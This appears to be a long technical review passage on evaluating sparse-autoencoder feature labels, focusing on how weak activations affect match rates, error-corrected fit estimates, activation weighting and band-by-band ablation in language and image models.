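Plotting a feature's strengths separately for each of several known concepts can reveal mixing without a judge. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, did this for Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1, comparing the models' own neurons with dictionary features on five labelled datasets. They call a unit separable if different concepts activate it at different strengths, even if several of them activate it. For k concepts, the score is

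√([H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k)

Here fᵢ is the distribution of the unit's strengths on concept i, M is the average of those distributions, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For two concepts whose strengths are spread evenly over ranges that overlap by half, it is about 0.71. These are the averages for Gemma 2 2B:

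| Concepts | Neurons | 16,000-feature SAE | 65,000-feature SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Named entities | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Dictionary features separate the concepts better than neurons do, and the larger dictionary does better than the smaller one, but considerable overlap remains. The scores may also overstate the features' advantage over neurons. A unit automatically scores 1 if all its activations belong to one concept, and a feature that rarely fires is more likely to meet this condition by chance than a neuron that is nearly always active.

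These averages cover all activation strengths, so they don't measure how well labels fit weak activations. The plots of single features are more useful for that. For some features, the distributions for different news topics are clearly separate, while for others they overlap completely. If one topic appears only at low strengths and another only at high ones, a plausible explanation is that the direction mixes the two topics. A threshold between them would then isolate the topic with stronger activations, but no threshold would work if the distributions overlapped completely.

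Fereidouni and colleagues also found that activation strength matters when removing a concept from a model. Their method weakens a unit mainly when it activates at strengths typical of the target concept. This worked better on dictionary features than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, while switching units off entirely did so in only 19 of 40. The separation by strength is therefore distinct enough to use, but the experiment doesn't show whether it comes from a mixed dictionary or from the model's own use of strength.

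### Confidence or a central case

The two explanations about how the model uses activation strength are still proposals. Templeton and colleagues support the central-case explanation with examples such as the bridge feature, but they don't test it against the alternative that weak activations reflect uncertainty in the model.

An evaluator could test which of the two explanations applies by editing the text. Suppose a feature for the country Jordan fires weakly on "Jordan" in a sentence that could be about a person. If strength represents confidence, adding a mention of Amman should raise the activation. The mention has to come before "Jordan", because later text can't affect the activation there. If the bridge feature fires weakly on "Alcatraz", making it clearer that the passage is about the prison should change the activation little. That edit mustn't mention the bridge, because doing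 so could raise the activation under either explanation.

The protein study contains a natural version of this comparison. Jedryszek and Crook divided the 17 features that passed their intruder test into seven "graded" and ten "context-restricted" ones. A graded feature fires strongly on its preferred amino acid in some contexts and weakly on many of that amino acid's other occurrences. A context-restricted feature fires strongly on only a small part of its amino acid's occurrences, and its weak firings are much less specific.

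One graded feature prefers leucine, and one context-restricted feature prefers glutamine. At a threshold of 15 per cent of the maximum, each fires on about half of all occurrences of its amino acid. When the threshold drops from 60 per cent to 15 per cent, the share of the leucine feature's firings that are on leucine falls from 100 per cent to 67 per cent. For the glutamine feature, the share on glutamine falls from 65 per cent to 8 per cent, only about twice glutamine's share of all residues.

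Boltz-1 receives the amino acid sequence as input, so weak firings on leucine are unlikely to reflect uncertainty about the amino acid, though they could reflect uncertainty about its surroundings. A central-case explanation fits them better. That explanation doesn't fit the glutamine feature, whose weak firings are nearly all on other amino acids. Interference, a mixed direction, and a context that several amino acids share are all plausible causes there. Jedryszek and Crook don't try to decide between these explanations.

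## Calculating the share of a feature's activity that its label explains

Once an evaluator has a match rate for every band, they combine the rates into a single figure for how much of the feature the label explains. This requires correcting the rates for false alarms and choosing how much weight to give each band, and the weights usually affect the figure more than the correction does.

### From match rates to true fits

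With m for a band's match rate and a for the false alarm rate, the estimate derived earlier for the share of firings that truly fit is

s = (m − a) / (1 − a)

Medical statisticians know this as a form of the Rogan–Gladen correction, proposed in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that act as judges. The general version also allows for a judge that misses true cases. If the scorer recognises only a share h of the firings that fit, then

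s = (m − a) / (h − a)

The simpler formula assumes that the scorer misses no true fit. Suppose a weak band has a match rate of 30 per cent and the false alarm rate is 10 per cent. The simpler formula then puts the true share at 22 per cent. If the scorer recognises only 80 per cent of the true fits, the true share is 29 per cent.

Scoring errors also flatten the measured curve over bands, because they multiply the difference in true share between any two bands by h − a. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones. With those error rates, a label that truly fitted 90 per cent of the top band and 30 per cent of the bottom one would get match rates of 84 and 48 per cent, a fall of 36 points instead of the true 60.

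The simple formula also assumes that the scorer treats firings that don't fit the label the same way it treats silent text. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes a comparable assumption when it estimates how many of 65,704 pairs drawn from reviews of scientific papers are similar. It measures the judge's errors on a sample that contained no pairs from two human reviewers, and it calls extending those measurements to such pairs "plausible but untested".

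The assumption is less plausible for weak firings. A scorer given the label "the Golden Gate Bridge" might accept 10 per cent of random passages but 25 per cent of passages about Alcatraz and other landmarks. If all the non-fitting firings in the weak band were on such landmark passages, a match rate of 30 per cent would mean that the label fitted only 7 per cent of the band, rather than 22. Rating a sample of the band's firings by hand gives both error rates directly. The sample doesn't need the same proportion of true fits as the band, but it should come from that band, since the scorer may well make more mistakes there than at the peak.

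The correction works badly for vague labels. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), it becomes unstable when the judge barely separates the two kinds of case, because the denominator is close to zero. At a false alarm rate of 80 per cent, each point of sampling error in the match rate produces an error of five points in the estimate.

*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimate can be negative if the match rate is below the false alarm rate. A negative share is meaningless by itself, but an evaluator averaging over many features should keep it, because replacing negative estimates with zero while leaving the overestimates alone would push the average up.

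### Three weightings of the same feature

Suppose the label of the invented exponential feature has match rates of 90 per cent for the strongest tenth of the firings, 60 per cent for the next four tenths and 30 per cent for the weakest half, with a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. The corrected shares are 89, 56 and 22 per cent. The explained share of the whole feature is then

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

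where each w is the fraction of the total that falls in that band. The total can be the number of firings, their summed activation or the sum of their squared activations. For strengths with a mean of 1, the part above a strength t holds e⁻ᵗ of the firings, (1 + t)e⁻ᵗ of the activation and (1 + t + t²/2)e⁻ᵗ of the squared activation. The top tenth starts at t = 2.30 and the top half at t = 0.69.

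| Weighting | Strongest 10% | Next 40% | Weakest 50% | Share the label explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firings | 10% | 40% | 50% | 42% |
| Activation | 33% | 52% | 15% | 61% |
| Squared activation | 60% | 37% | 3% | 74% |

Without the correction, the three results would have been 48, 65 and 77 per cent, so the correction changes each by 3 to 6 points. The weighting changes the result by 32 points. Sampling error is small by comparison, at about 3 points for each figure if the evaluator scores 100 passages per band.

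A dashboard reader needs the 42 per cent figure, which is the chance that the label fits a token picked at random from those that activate the feature.

The 61 per cent is a share of the feature's total output. It is useful to someone who wants to know what the feature contributes to the model, provided that a firing's effect is roughly proportional to its strength.

Squared activation matters for reconstruction because SAE training minimises a squared error. Removing a feature of strength f, with a direction of length one, adds roughly f² to that error. The label therefore fits about 74 per cent of this feature's contribution to reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues report that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity at the weak end without adding much reconstruction error. That would be unsurprising for the invented feature, since the weakest half of its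 firings has only 3 per cent of its squared activation. But those firings have 15 per cent of its activation, so a small loss in reconstruction doesn't establish that the model can do without them.

The weighting also determines how much a mistaken assumption changes the result. If the scorer accepts 25 per cent of the non-fitting firings in the weakest half, as in the Alcatraz example, the explained share drops from 42 to 34 per cent of firings and from 61 to 59 per cent of activation, but stays at 74 per cent of squared activation.

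Wide bands can bias the activation-weighted figure. Most passages drawn at random from the top tenth will be near its lower end, so if the label fits better towards the peak, the figure will be too low. Narrower bands reduce this bias. Drawing firings with probability proportional to their strength removes it, because the plain match rate of such a sample is already weighted by activation.

*SAEBench* (2025) tests each feature's label on ten random texts, two of the texts that activate the feature most strongly, and two drawn in proportion to activation. Its score is the accuracy over all 14 texts, not the share of activity that the label explains. If the feature is inactive on all ten random texts, a label gets 71 per cent when the scorer judges that it fits none of the 14, and 86 per cent when the scorer judges that it fits only the two strongest.

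### The plot weighted by activation level

An ordinary histogram of activations gives every firing the same area, so the weak ones dominate it. Cammarata and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Curve Detectors*, a study of the older image classifier InceptionV1. The height of their plot at each activation strength x is x multiplied by how common that strength is. The area under the plot is the average activation, and colouring it by image content shows how much each kind of image contributes to that average.

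The method was applied to a neuron that responds to curves at a particular angle. The neuron fires in 11 per cent of cases, and its positive activations follow an exponential distribution. Without seeing the activations, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves at the wrong angle. Strong activations were highly selective for curves but too rare to see on the unweighted plot. On the plot weighted by activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the total.

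Cammarata and colleagues call this measure conservative, partly because some later steps in the network keep only the highest value in a region. They attribute the other 45 per cent to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. When they visualised what had excited the neuron, they found faint curves in many of the images rated as unrelated, which gives some support to the labelling-error explanation. Still, 55 per cent is low for a neuron they had chosen as a clear case, and that figure includes the imperfect curves.

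For the exponential feature, the ordinary plot is highest at zero, while the weighted plot starts at zero and peaks at the average strength. Half of the total activation comes from firings above about 1.7 times the average, which make up 19 per cent of all firings.

Bricken and colleagues drew the same plot for their Arabic feature to judge how much its false positives at low strengths mattered. They found that most of the activation came from text in Arabic script, but gave no percentage. Arabic script accounted for 81 per cent of all firings and 98 per cent of strong ones, so if its share rose steadily with strength, the activation-weighted share must lie between those two figures. The label would have looked good under any of the three weightings, so the plot added little information. Such a plot is more useful for a feature whose label fits only a minority of its firings.

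### The dispute over the Golden Gate Bridge feature

The bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet may be such a case. In the 2024 LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critic argued that the feature's name gave a false sense of security. The critic wrote that the median firing was "irrelevant" to the bridge by Anthropic's own rubric, and that the name fit only very strong firings, which the critic estimated by eye from the published graph to be under 10 per cent of the total. The critic also objected to showing examples from evenly spaced intervals instead of deciles, and suggested printing the share of firings in each interval.

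Templeton and colleagues had already played down the weak activations in their paper. A commenter on the post similarly argued that removing small activations affects the model's predictions less, so a better measure would be the feature's summed activation on text about the bridge divided by its summed activation on all text.

The critic divides by the number of firings, and the commenter divides by the total activation. Templeton and colleagues were concerned with the effect on behaviour, for which activation is only a stand-in. All of them could be right about the same feature. If the label fitted all of the strongest tenth of the exponential feature's firings and none of the rest, it would explain 10 per cent of the firings, 33 per cent of the activation and 60 per cent of the squared activation.

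Even weighted by activation, then, the label would explain only a third of the feature's activity in that case. For the strongest tenth of firings to supply half of the total activation, they would have to be nine times as strong on average as the others. In an exponential distribution they are only 4.4 times as strong. The real feature may have a heavier tail, but neither side calculated the ratio. The critic's figure was also read from a graph, and it depends on how closely a firing must match the label to count.

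The commenter didn't think weak activations could be ignored, either, because a model might represent something like deception through weak activations of several features at once, and labels based on their peaks would miss it. The critic suggested hiding every activation below about half the feature's maximum, but that changes the denominator again. In the exponential example with 10,000 firings, the label would fit every remaining activation, but the cut-off would remove more than 99 per cent of the firings and about 96 per cent of the activation.

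The critic's strongest point concerns alarms, such as a safeguard that shuts a model down whenever a "code error" feature fires. The right denominator for an alarm is the number of firings, so a weak firing counts as much as a strong one.

The same argument would apply to similar names today. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features commonly have a clear focus at their peak and noisier activations below it. One of its features responds most strongly to nuclear weapons and seems to respond more weakly to international conflict in general. Calling it "international conflict" would raise the explained share under every weighting, because the label would cover both. But readers would learn less about the strongest activations from that label, and the explained share doesn't measure this loss.

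### Over a whole dictionary

No published study seems to give the activation-weighted share for a large set of features. The closest figures come from Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who weighted each feature's label score by how often the feature fires. They were concerned about features that fire on more than about a tenth of all tokens, often seem to mean nothing, and hardly affect an unweighted average.

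Suppose a dictionary has 9,900 features that each fire on one token in 100,000 and have perfect labels, and 100 features that each fire on half of all tokens and have worthless labels. The plain average score is 99 per cent, but the average weighted by how often each feature fires is 0.2 per cent. The weighted average is a much better description of what someone would find on opening a random text.

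The weighting made a difference on real dictionaries too. Smith and colleagues compared several types, each with 131,000 features, on Gemma 2 9B. The plain average scores showed no clear pattern, but when weighted by frequency, labels generally scored worse in dictionaries with more features active per token, except in the types they had trained to avoid very frequent features. Their score was a rank correlation between predicted and actual strengths, so even the weighted average isn't the share of activity that labels explain. Weighting by frequency also ignores how strongly features fire.

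Bricken and colleagues found that their 4,096 features recovered 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides, but this figure doesn't depend on the features' labels. To make the measure reflect the labels, they suggested replacing each feature's activations with those a language model predicts from its label. They estimated that doing this naively for 100,000 features would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices for a single text of 4,096 tokens.

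The activation-weighted share would be far easier to obtain. An evaluator could draw 1,000 firings from the whole dictionary, each with probability proportional to its strength, and have a scorer compare each with its feature's label. Another 1,000 passages where the features don't fire would give the false alarm rate. The standard error of the match rate would be at most 1.6 percentage points. At the detection prices quoted earlier, the scoring would cost less than a dollar, even with a separate prompt for every passage. To put strengths on a common scale, the evaluator would first have to multiply each by the length of its feature's direction, as Templeton and colleagues do. A few very active features could still supply most of the sample, so the evaluator should report how many different features it contains.

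## Measuring how much of the causal effect comes from weak activations

Summed activation measures how much a feature adds to the model's internal vectors, but some of that contribution may have little effect on later layers. To find out how much the output depends on weak activations, an evaluator has to remove them and see how the output changes.

### Ablating one band at a time

Ablating a feature means setting it to zero and recording how the model's output changes. The evaluator measures how much of a feature's causal effect comes from one band of activation strengths by ablating the feature only when its activation falls in that band.

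1. Sort the feature's firings on a large sample of text into bands, and draw some at random from each.
2. For each firing, run the model once normally and once with the feature's contribution (its strength times its direction) subtracted at that token. The rest of the activation vector stays the same, including the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.
3. Record the change in the output. The usual measure is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token.
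4. Multiply each band's average effect by its number of firings, and divide by the total over all bands.

causal share of band i = nᵢeᵢ / (n₁e₁ + n₂e₂ + …)

Here nᵢ is the number of firings in band i and eᵢ is their average effect. Suppose ablation raises the loss by an average of 0.10 for the strongest 1,000 firings and 0.01 for the weakest 5,000. A strong firing then has ten times the effect of a weak one, but the strong band's total effect is only twice as large (100 versus 50).

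Effects probably vary a lot within a band, so estimating their average takes more firings than estimating a match rate. If their standard deviation is three times their average, the standard error is 30 per cent of the average with 100 firings and about 9 per cent with 1,000.

Each ablation also needs its own run of the model. A faster method uses the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. Multiplying the gradient along a feature's direction by the feature's strength gives an estimate of the ablation effect, called an attribution. One backward pass through the model gives attributions for every feature in a text. Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between attributions and true ablation effects in their case studies. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) found in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that gradient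 estimates had the right sign for 91 to 97 per cent of single-feature ablations with any effect, depending on the model. These estimates are accurate enough to choose which activations to test by ablation.

The evaluator can estimate how much of the causal effect a label explains by weighting each band's corrected match rate by the band's share of the effect. This assumes that, within each band, firings that fit the label have the same average effect as those that don't. If 22 per cent of the firings in a weak band fit the label, but they have three times the average effect of the rest, the label explains 46 per cent of the band's effect. The evaluator can avoid this assumption by scoring the same firings that were ablated.

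### Signed and absolute effects

Ablating a feature raises the loss at some tokens and lowers it at others. Adding these changes with their signs gives the feature's net benefit to prediction, while adding their absolute values gives the total amount of change. The share of the effect attributed to weak activations depends on which sum the evaluator uses.

Suppose a model correctly gives each of two possible next tokens a probability of one half. Ablating a weak firing lowers the first token's score by 0.2 relative to the second's, and ablating a firing ten times as strong lowers it by 2.

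| Firing | Change in loss if the first token comes next | Change if the second does | Signed average | Absolute average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | +0.105 | −0.095 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| Strong | +1.434 | −0.566 | 0.434 | 1.000 |

The strong firing has 10 times the absolute effect of the weak one but 87 times the signed effect. If weak firings were ten times as common as strong ones, they would account for half of the total absolute effect and about 10 per cent of the total signed effect. Summing absolute effects is therefore roughly like weighting firings by activation, while summing signed effects is closer to weighting them by squared activation.

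Signed totals can also be close to zero. If one band's effects sum to +50 and another's to −45, their shares of the total are 1,000% and −900%. In that case, reporting the band totals is better than reporting their shares.

A third measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the model's whole predicted distribution before and after ablation. It is never negative, so effects can't cancel, and for small changes it grows with the square of the change. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports 303 ablations of SAE features in Pythia-410M, a small language model. Activation strength had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the measured divergence. A quadratic formula that also included the model's sensitivity to each change reached a correlation of 0.997. Squaring the strengths doesn't change their ranking, so the improvement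 must come from including sensitivity.

*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) derives a similar rule, that the influence of ablating a feature is proportional to its expected squared activation. The proof assumes a linear model with Gaussian noise, and the constant of proportionality differs between features.

### One token or the whole context

Ablating a feature at one token measures the effect of that firing alone. But if the feature fires on five words in a passage, removing one firing may change little because the other four may carry much the same information. Ablating all five measures their joint effect but doesn't separate the effect of weak firings from that of strong ones.

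Bricken and colleagues ablated their Arabic feature over whole contexts at two levels of activation, one about half the other. At both levels, the feature helped the model predict Arabic script, and the only tokens it made less likely were punctuation marks shared with other scripts. Its effects were larger where it was more active. This is good evidence about the upper half of the range, but weak evidence about firings at a tenth of the maximum.

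A compromise is to ablate, within a context, every firing in the chosen band and leave the feature's other firings alone. The bands' separate effects still may not add up to the effect of ablating the whole feature, because the loss isn't linear. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives an idea of how large the discrepancy can be. For the 50 features with the largest effects in each of nine models, the researchers split each feature's contribution into two parts and removed them separately. The two effects added up to between 88 and 112 per cent of the effect of removing the whole contribution. An evaluator should therefore also ablate all the bands at once and report how far the result differs from the sum of their separate effects.

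### Does the peak matter most?

The case for concentrating on strong activations begins with the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues. Effects there are nearly proportional to strength because the features come from the last processing step before the output:

effect of feature i on the score of token v ≈ fᵢ · wᵢᵥ

Here fᵢ is the feature's strength, v is a possible next token, and wᵢᵥ is a fixed number calculated from the model's weights. The relation is approximate because the model applies a final rescaling step, layer normalisation.

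A weak activation therefore promotes the same next tokens as a strong one, but less strongly. So a description of the feature's effect on the output could be right at every strength, even if a label for the text that activates it is wrong for weak activations.

In a deeper model, later layers can amplify a feature's contribution or ignore it. For such models, Bricken and colleagues rely on the heuristics that deep models contain many nearly linear pathways and probably represent features linearly at each layer. They add that, by continuity, larger activations must have larger effects when the activations are small enough.

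Experiments by Guo and colleagues on four deeper models give this some support. They added feature directions to the activations and compared the change in the answer's probability with the gradient's linear prediction. When the addition was as large as the feature's maximum activation, the prediction had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times the maximum, it was wrong by more than half for most of them. A correct sign doesn't establish proportionality, but the linear prediction seems much more reliable within a feature's normal range than beyond it.

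The largest activations may not account for most of the total effect, even if larger activations have larger effects, because the largest ones can be rare. In the invented exponential feature, only 74 of the 10,000 firings are above half the maximum.

| If the effect is proportional to | Weakest 5,000 firings | Firings in between | Strongest 74 firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 15% | 80% | 4% |
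| Squared strength | 3% | 83% | 13% |

If a firing's effect is proportional to its activation, the weakest half of the firings contributes more than three times as much to the total effect as the peak, but the peak contributes about four times as much as the weakest half if the effect grows with the square of the activation. In both cases, more than 80 per cent of the total comes from the moderate firings in between. An explainer given only the forty strongest firings gets no examples of these.

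### Top Impact in an image classifier

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how a neuron's effect is distributed over its activation range in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They ablated every channel of the network, one at a time, and tested it on the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. (A channel is a neuron that the network applies at every position in an image.) The impact of a channel on image x is

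I(x) = ½ · [ΔAcc(x) − ΔL(x)]

ΔAcc is the classifier's accuracy on the image with the channel minus its accuracy without it, divided by the number of images the full network classifies correctly. ΔL is the same difference in loss, divided by the network's total loss. A positive impact means the channel helps.

They then ranked the images by the channel's average activation and calculated how much of the total absolute impact comes from the top fraction β:

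TI(β) = (sum of |I(x)| over the top β of images) / (sum of |I(x)| over all images)

They call this Top Impact. If every image mattered equally, it would equal β. These are the averages over channels, with the four main stages of the network shown separately:

| Images with the highest activation | First layer | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.11% | 0.27% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
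| Top 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 14.8% | 16.5% | 28.3% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 59.5% | 62.1% | 76.9% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The 100 images with the strongest activations, the top 0.2 per cent, account for only 1.5 per cent of the impact, although each has on average nearly eight times the impact of a typical image. One of the labelling methods that Oikarinen and Weng discuss uses only 15 images, which account for about a quarter of one per cent. Strongly activating images account for more of the impact in later layers, but even there the top tenth account for well under half.

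Lower activations can also have a different meaning. One channel in the last stage responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

Like the percentiles in the earlier experiment with image models, these percentages don't transfer directly to dictionary features. For a feature that fires on one token in ten thousand, the top 0.01 per cent of tokens would account for the entire impact, so an evaluator would need to calculate Top Impact over the feature's firings alone. A dictionary feature is also usually at zero, whereas a ResNet channel may be moderately active on most images. Setting such a channel to zero removes something later layers normally receive, which could disturb many predictions for reasons unrelated to any concept in the image.

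Taking absolute values may also inflate the lower range's share of the impact. Suppose a channel has an impact of 1 on each of 1,000 images and an impact of 0.02 on each of the other 49,000, positive on half of them and negative on the other half. The 1,000 images account for only about 51 per cent of the absolute impact, although the channel's net benefit comes entirely from them. Oikarinen and Weng don't report how much of the lower range's impact cancels out. Their result shows that a neuron changes the output over most of its range, but not that it improves the predictions there.

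### What ablations of dictionary features have shown

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have ablated SAE features one activation band at a time. Existing experiments compare different features or test each feature at a single strength.

Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They ablated each active feature and measured how much it contributed to the model predicting "Sacramento" over "Albany". Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. Features for the Los Angeles Lakers, California and Los Angeles were among the five with the largest effects, but ranked only 70th, 97th and 162nd by activation. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

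Guo and colleagues give another hand-picked example, in which Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating one feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating a second feature changed the activations only a quarter as much but raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, so the second feature had been making the right answer less likely.

Both examples show that a weaker feature can matter more than a stronger one, so it is risky to estimate causal shares from activation alone. They don't show that weak firings of a single feature matter, since the Lakers feature could rank 70th in the prompt and still be near its own maximum. The effect of a firing depends on its strength and on how sensitive the output is to the feature at that point, and the two can vary together. Guo and colleagues show that the average effect of an ablation includes a term for this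 relationship. For many of the features they studied, that term was larger than the one based on average strength. If a feature's weak firings occur mostly in texts where the model's prediction is uncertain, they could have more effect than their strength suggests.

Most other causal evidence comes from strong activations. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) ablated features that their analysis of the weights had linked to particular tokens, using the text that activated each feature most. The median change in the associated token's score was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features that added a vector of the same size. These features clearly affect the scores of their associated tokens at peak activation, but the test didn't cover weaker activations.

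Steering experiments use activations even further from the weak range. Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. That activation is 200 times as strong as a firing at a twentieth of the maximum. The result supports the label as a description of what the feature can make the model do, but it doesn't show what the feature's weak firings do.

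Results may also depend on the dictionary. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that fire on a single vocabulary token. Ablating such a feature lowered the model's score for that token in 178 of the 208 combinations of layer and dictionary they tested. In the LlamaScope family of dictionaries, the token's rank usually recovered almost completely, which suggests that other features carried the same information. When features are redundant in this way, ablating them one at a time can make every activation band look unimportant.

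*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that features that fire rarely were more likely to be causally important in three types of SAE, but less likely in TopK dictionaries. A band-by-band study would therefore need to cover several types of dictionary.

### Causal tests of labels

The ablations above measure how much a feature affects the output, not whether its label describes that effect. Paulo and colleagues test this with intervention scoring. An explainer describes what changes when the researchers increase a feature's activation, and a scorer judges whether the description fits text generated under the intervention better than ordinary text:

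S = average of [log p(label | text with the intervention) − log p(label | text without it)]

A very strong intervention could make the model repeat one word, an effect that would be easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount, measured by KL divergence.

In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with higher fuzzing scores had slightly lower intervention scores. This suggests that some features are easier to explain by their effects than by the text that activates them. For example, one feature makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its detection score is only 0.6. The result doesn't mean that accurate labels predict effects less well, because the two scores came from different labels, one describing the text that activates the feature and the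 other describing its effect.

Weak activations that seem unrelated may still have a common effect. An evaluator could check which next tokens become less likely when the feature is ablated in each activation band. If the same tokens become less likely in every band, a label describing the output would cover firings that a label describing the input misses. Intervention scores can't replace this check because they depend on the strength chosen for the intervention, not the strengths at which the feature normally fires.

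*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* uses a stricter test on GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. If a neuron represents years, copying its value from the prompt "The year after 2000 is" into the prompt "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers ran similar tests on unit conversion, comparing numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. They ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's labels for the concept had scored, then copied the values of whole groups at once.

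On most tasks, these groups changed the answers about as often as randomly chosen neurons. Only the groups chosen by labels about numbers did better. Groups chosen by how closely their activations followed the concept did far better than either, so the neurons contained the relevant information, but the labels were a poor guide to which neurons had it. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour on any task.

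That failure concerns individual neurons, so it may be due as much to the neurons as to their labels. The method could still help with weak activations in dictionary features, because it uses values that occur in real text. An evaluator could copy a feature's value from a text where the feature fires weakly into one where it fires strongly, and see how much of the labelled behaviour remains.

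## Handling weak activations in practice

If researchers know that a label fails at weak activations, they can remove those activations or describe them better. Removing them is easy but discards any information they held. Better descriptions keep that information but are longer and take more text and scoring to produce.

### Cutting activations off below a threshold

The easiest remedy is to set every activation below some threshold to zero. Templeton and colleagues saw an improvement from this but give no figures for it. The invented exponential feature illustrates what such a threshold removes. Its strengths have a mean of 1 and a maximum of about 9.8, so a threshold of 1 is about a tenth of the maximum.

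| Threshold | Firings removed | Activation removed | Squared activation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 2 | 86% | 59% | 32% |

The last column is roughly the share of the feature's contribution to reconstruction that the threshold removes. A low threshold removes many firings but almost none of that contribution, though the loss grows quickly as the threshold rises.

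The label in the earlier example truly fits 89 per cent of the strongest tenth of firings, 56 per cent of the next four tenths and 22 per cent of the weakest half. A threshold that removes the weakest half raises the overall fit from 42 to 63 per cent, but the label fits no better than before at any given strength. The threshold also removes about a quarter of the firings that the label fitted.

A dictionary can also learn its own thresholds. In an ordinary SAE, the sparsity penalty that turns weak activations off also makes strong ones too low. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by separating the decision to fire from the estimate of strength:

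feature i is on if wᵢ · x + gᵢ > 0

strength when on = sᵢ(wᵢ · x) + bᵢ

Here gᵢ and bᵢ are learned offsets and sᵢ is a learned positive scale. The penalty applies only to the first line, the gate. Suppose sᵢ is 1, gᵢ is −3 and bᵢ is −1. A token whose product wᵢ · x is 2.9 leaves the feature at zero, while a token at 3.1 gives it a strength of 2.1. The feature's strength is never between 0 and 2. This is equivalent to a single encoder with the JumpReLU activation function, which stays at zero up to a threshold and then jumps.

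On models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs typically needed about half as many active features as ordinary SAEs for a similar reconstruction. They also corrected the ordinary SAEs' tendency to make activations too low. Each training step of a gated SAE takes 50 per cent more compute.

The evidence that gating improves labels is much weaker. Raters judged 342 features from gated and ordinary SAEs, mostly without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 (not interpretable) to 2 (interpretable), gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The raters mainly looked for an explanation of the strongest examples, so even a clear difference would have revealed little about weak activations. The raters for *Jumping Ahead*, the paper on JumpReLU SAEs, gave each feature only a single verdict. Neither study shows that a learned threshold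 makes labels fit weak activations better.

### Features that are only on or off

Another option is to remove differences in activation strength altogether, as Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) do in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*. They hoped to fix cases like one feature of a small language model, which fires inside Python documentation strings in its top seven activation deciles but in many contexts unrelated to code in the lower ones.

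One kind of binary dictionary keeps the k strongest features at each token and sets each to exactly 1. An active feature therefore always adds the same vector to the reconstruction, and it has no weak activations on which its label could fail. The jump from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.

They tested this mainly on skip transcoders, scoring labels for 400 features per dictionary. Their measure was F₁, which combines the match rate m and the false alarm rate a. With equal numbers of active and silent passages, it is

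F₁ = 2m / (1 + m + a)

These are the results for SmolLM2 1.7B, the larger of the two models:

| Score | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, all features equal | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, all features equal | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by firing frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted by firing frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

F₁ can give weak labels fairly high scores on such a test. A label gets 0.67 if the scorer accepts it for every passage, or if it has a match rate of 50 per cent and no false alarms. A score of 0.839 is better evidence, because it requires a match rate of at least 72 per cent.

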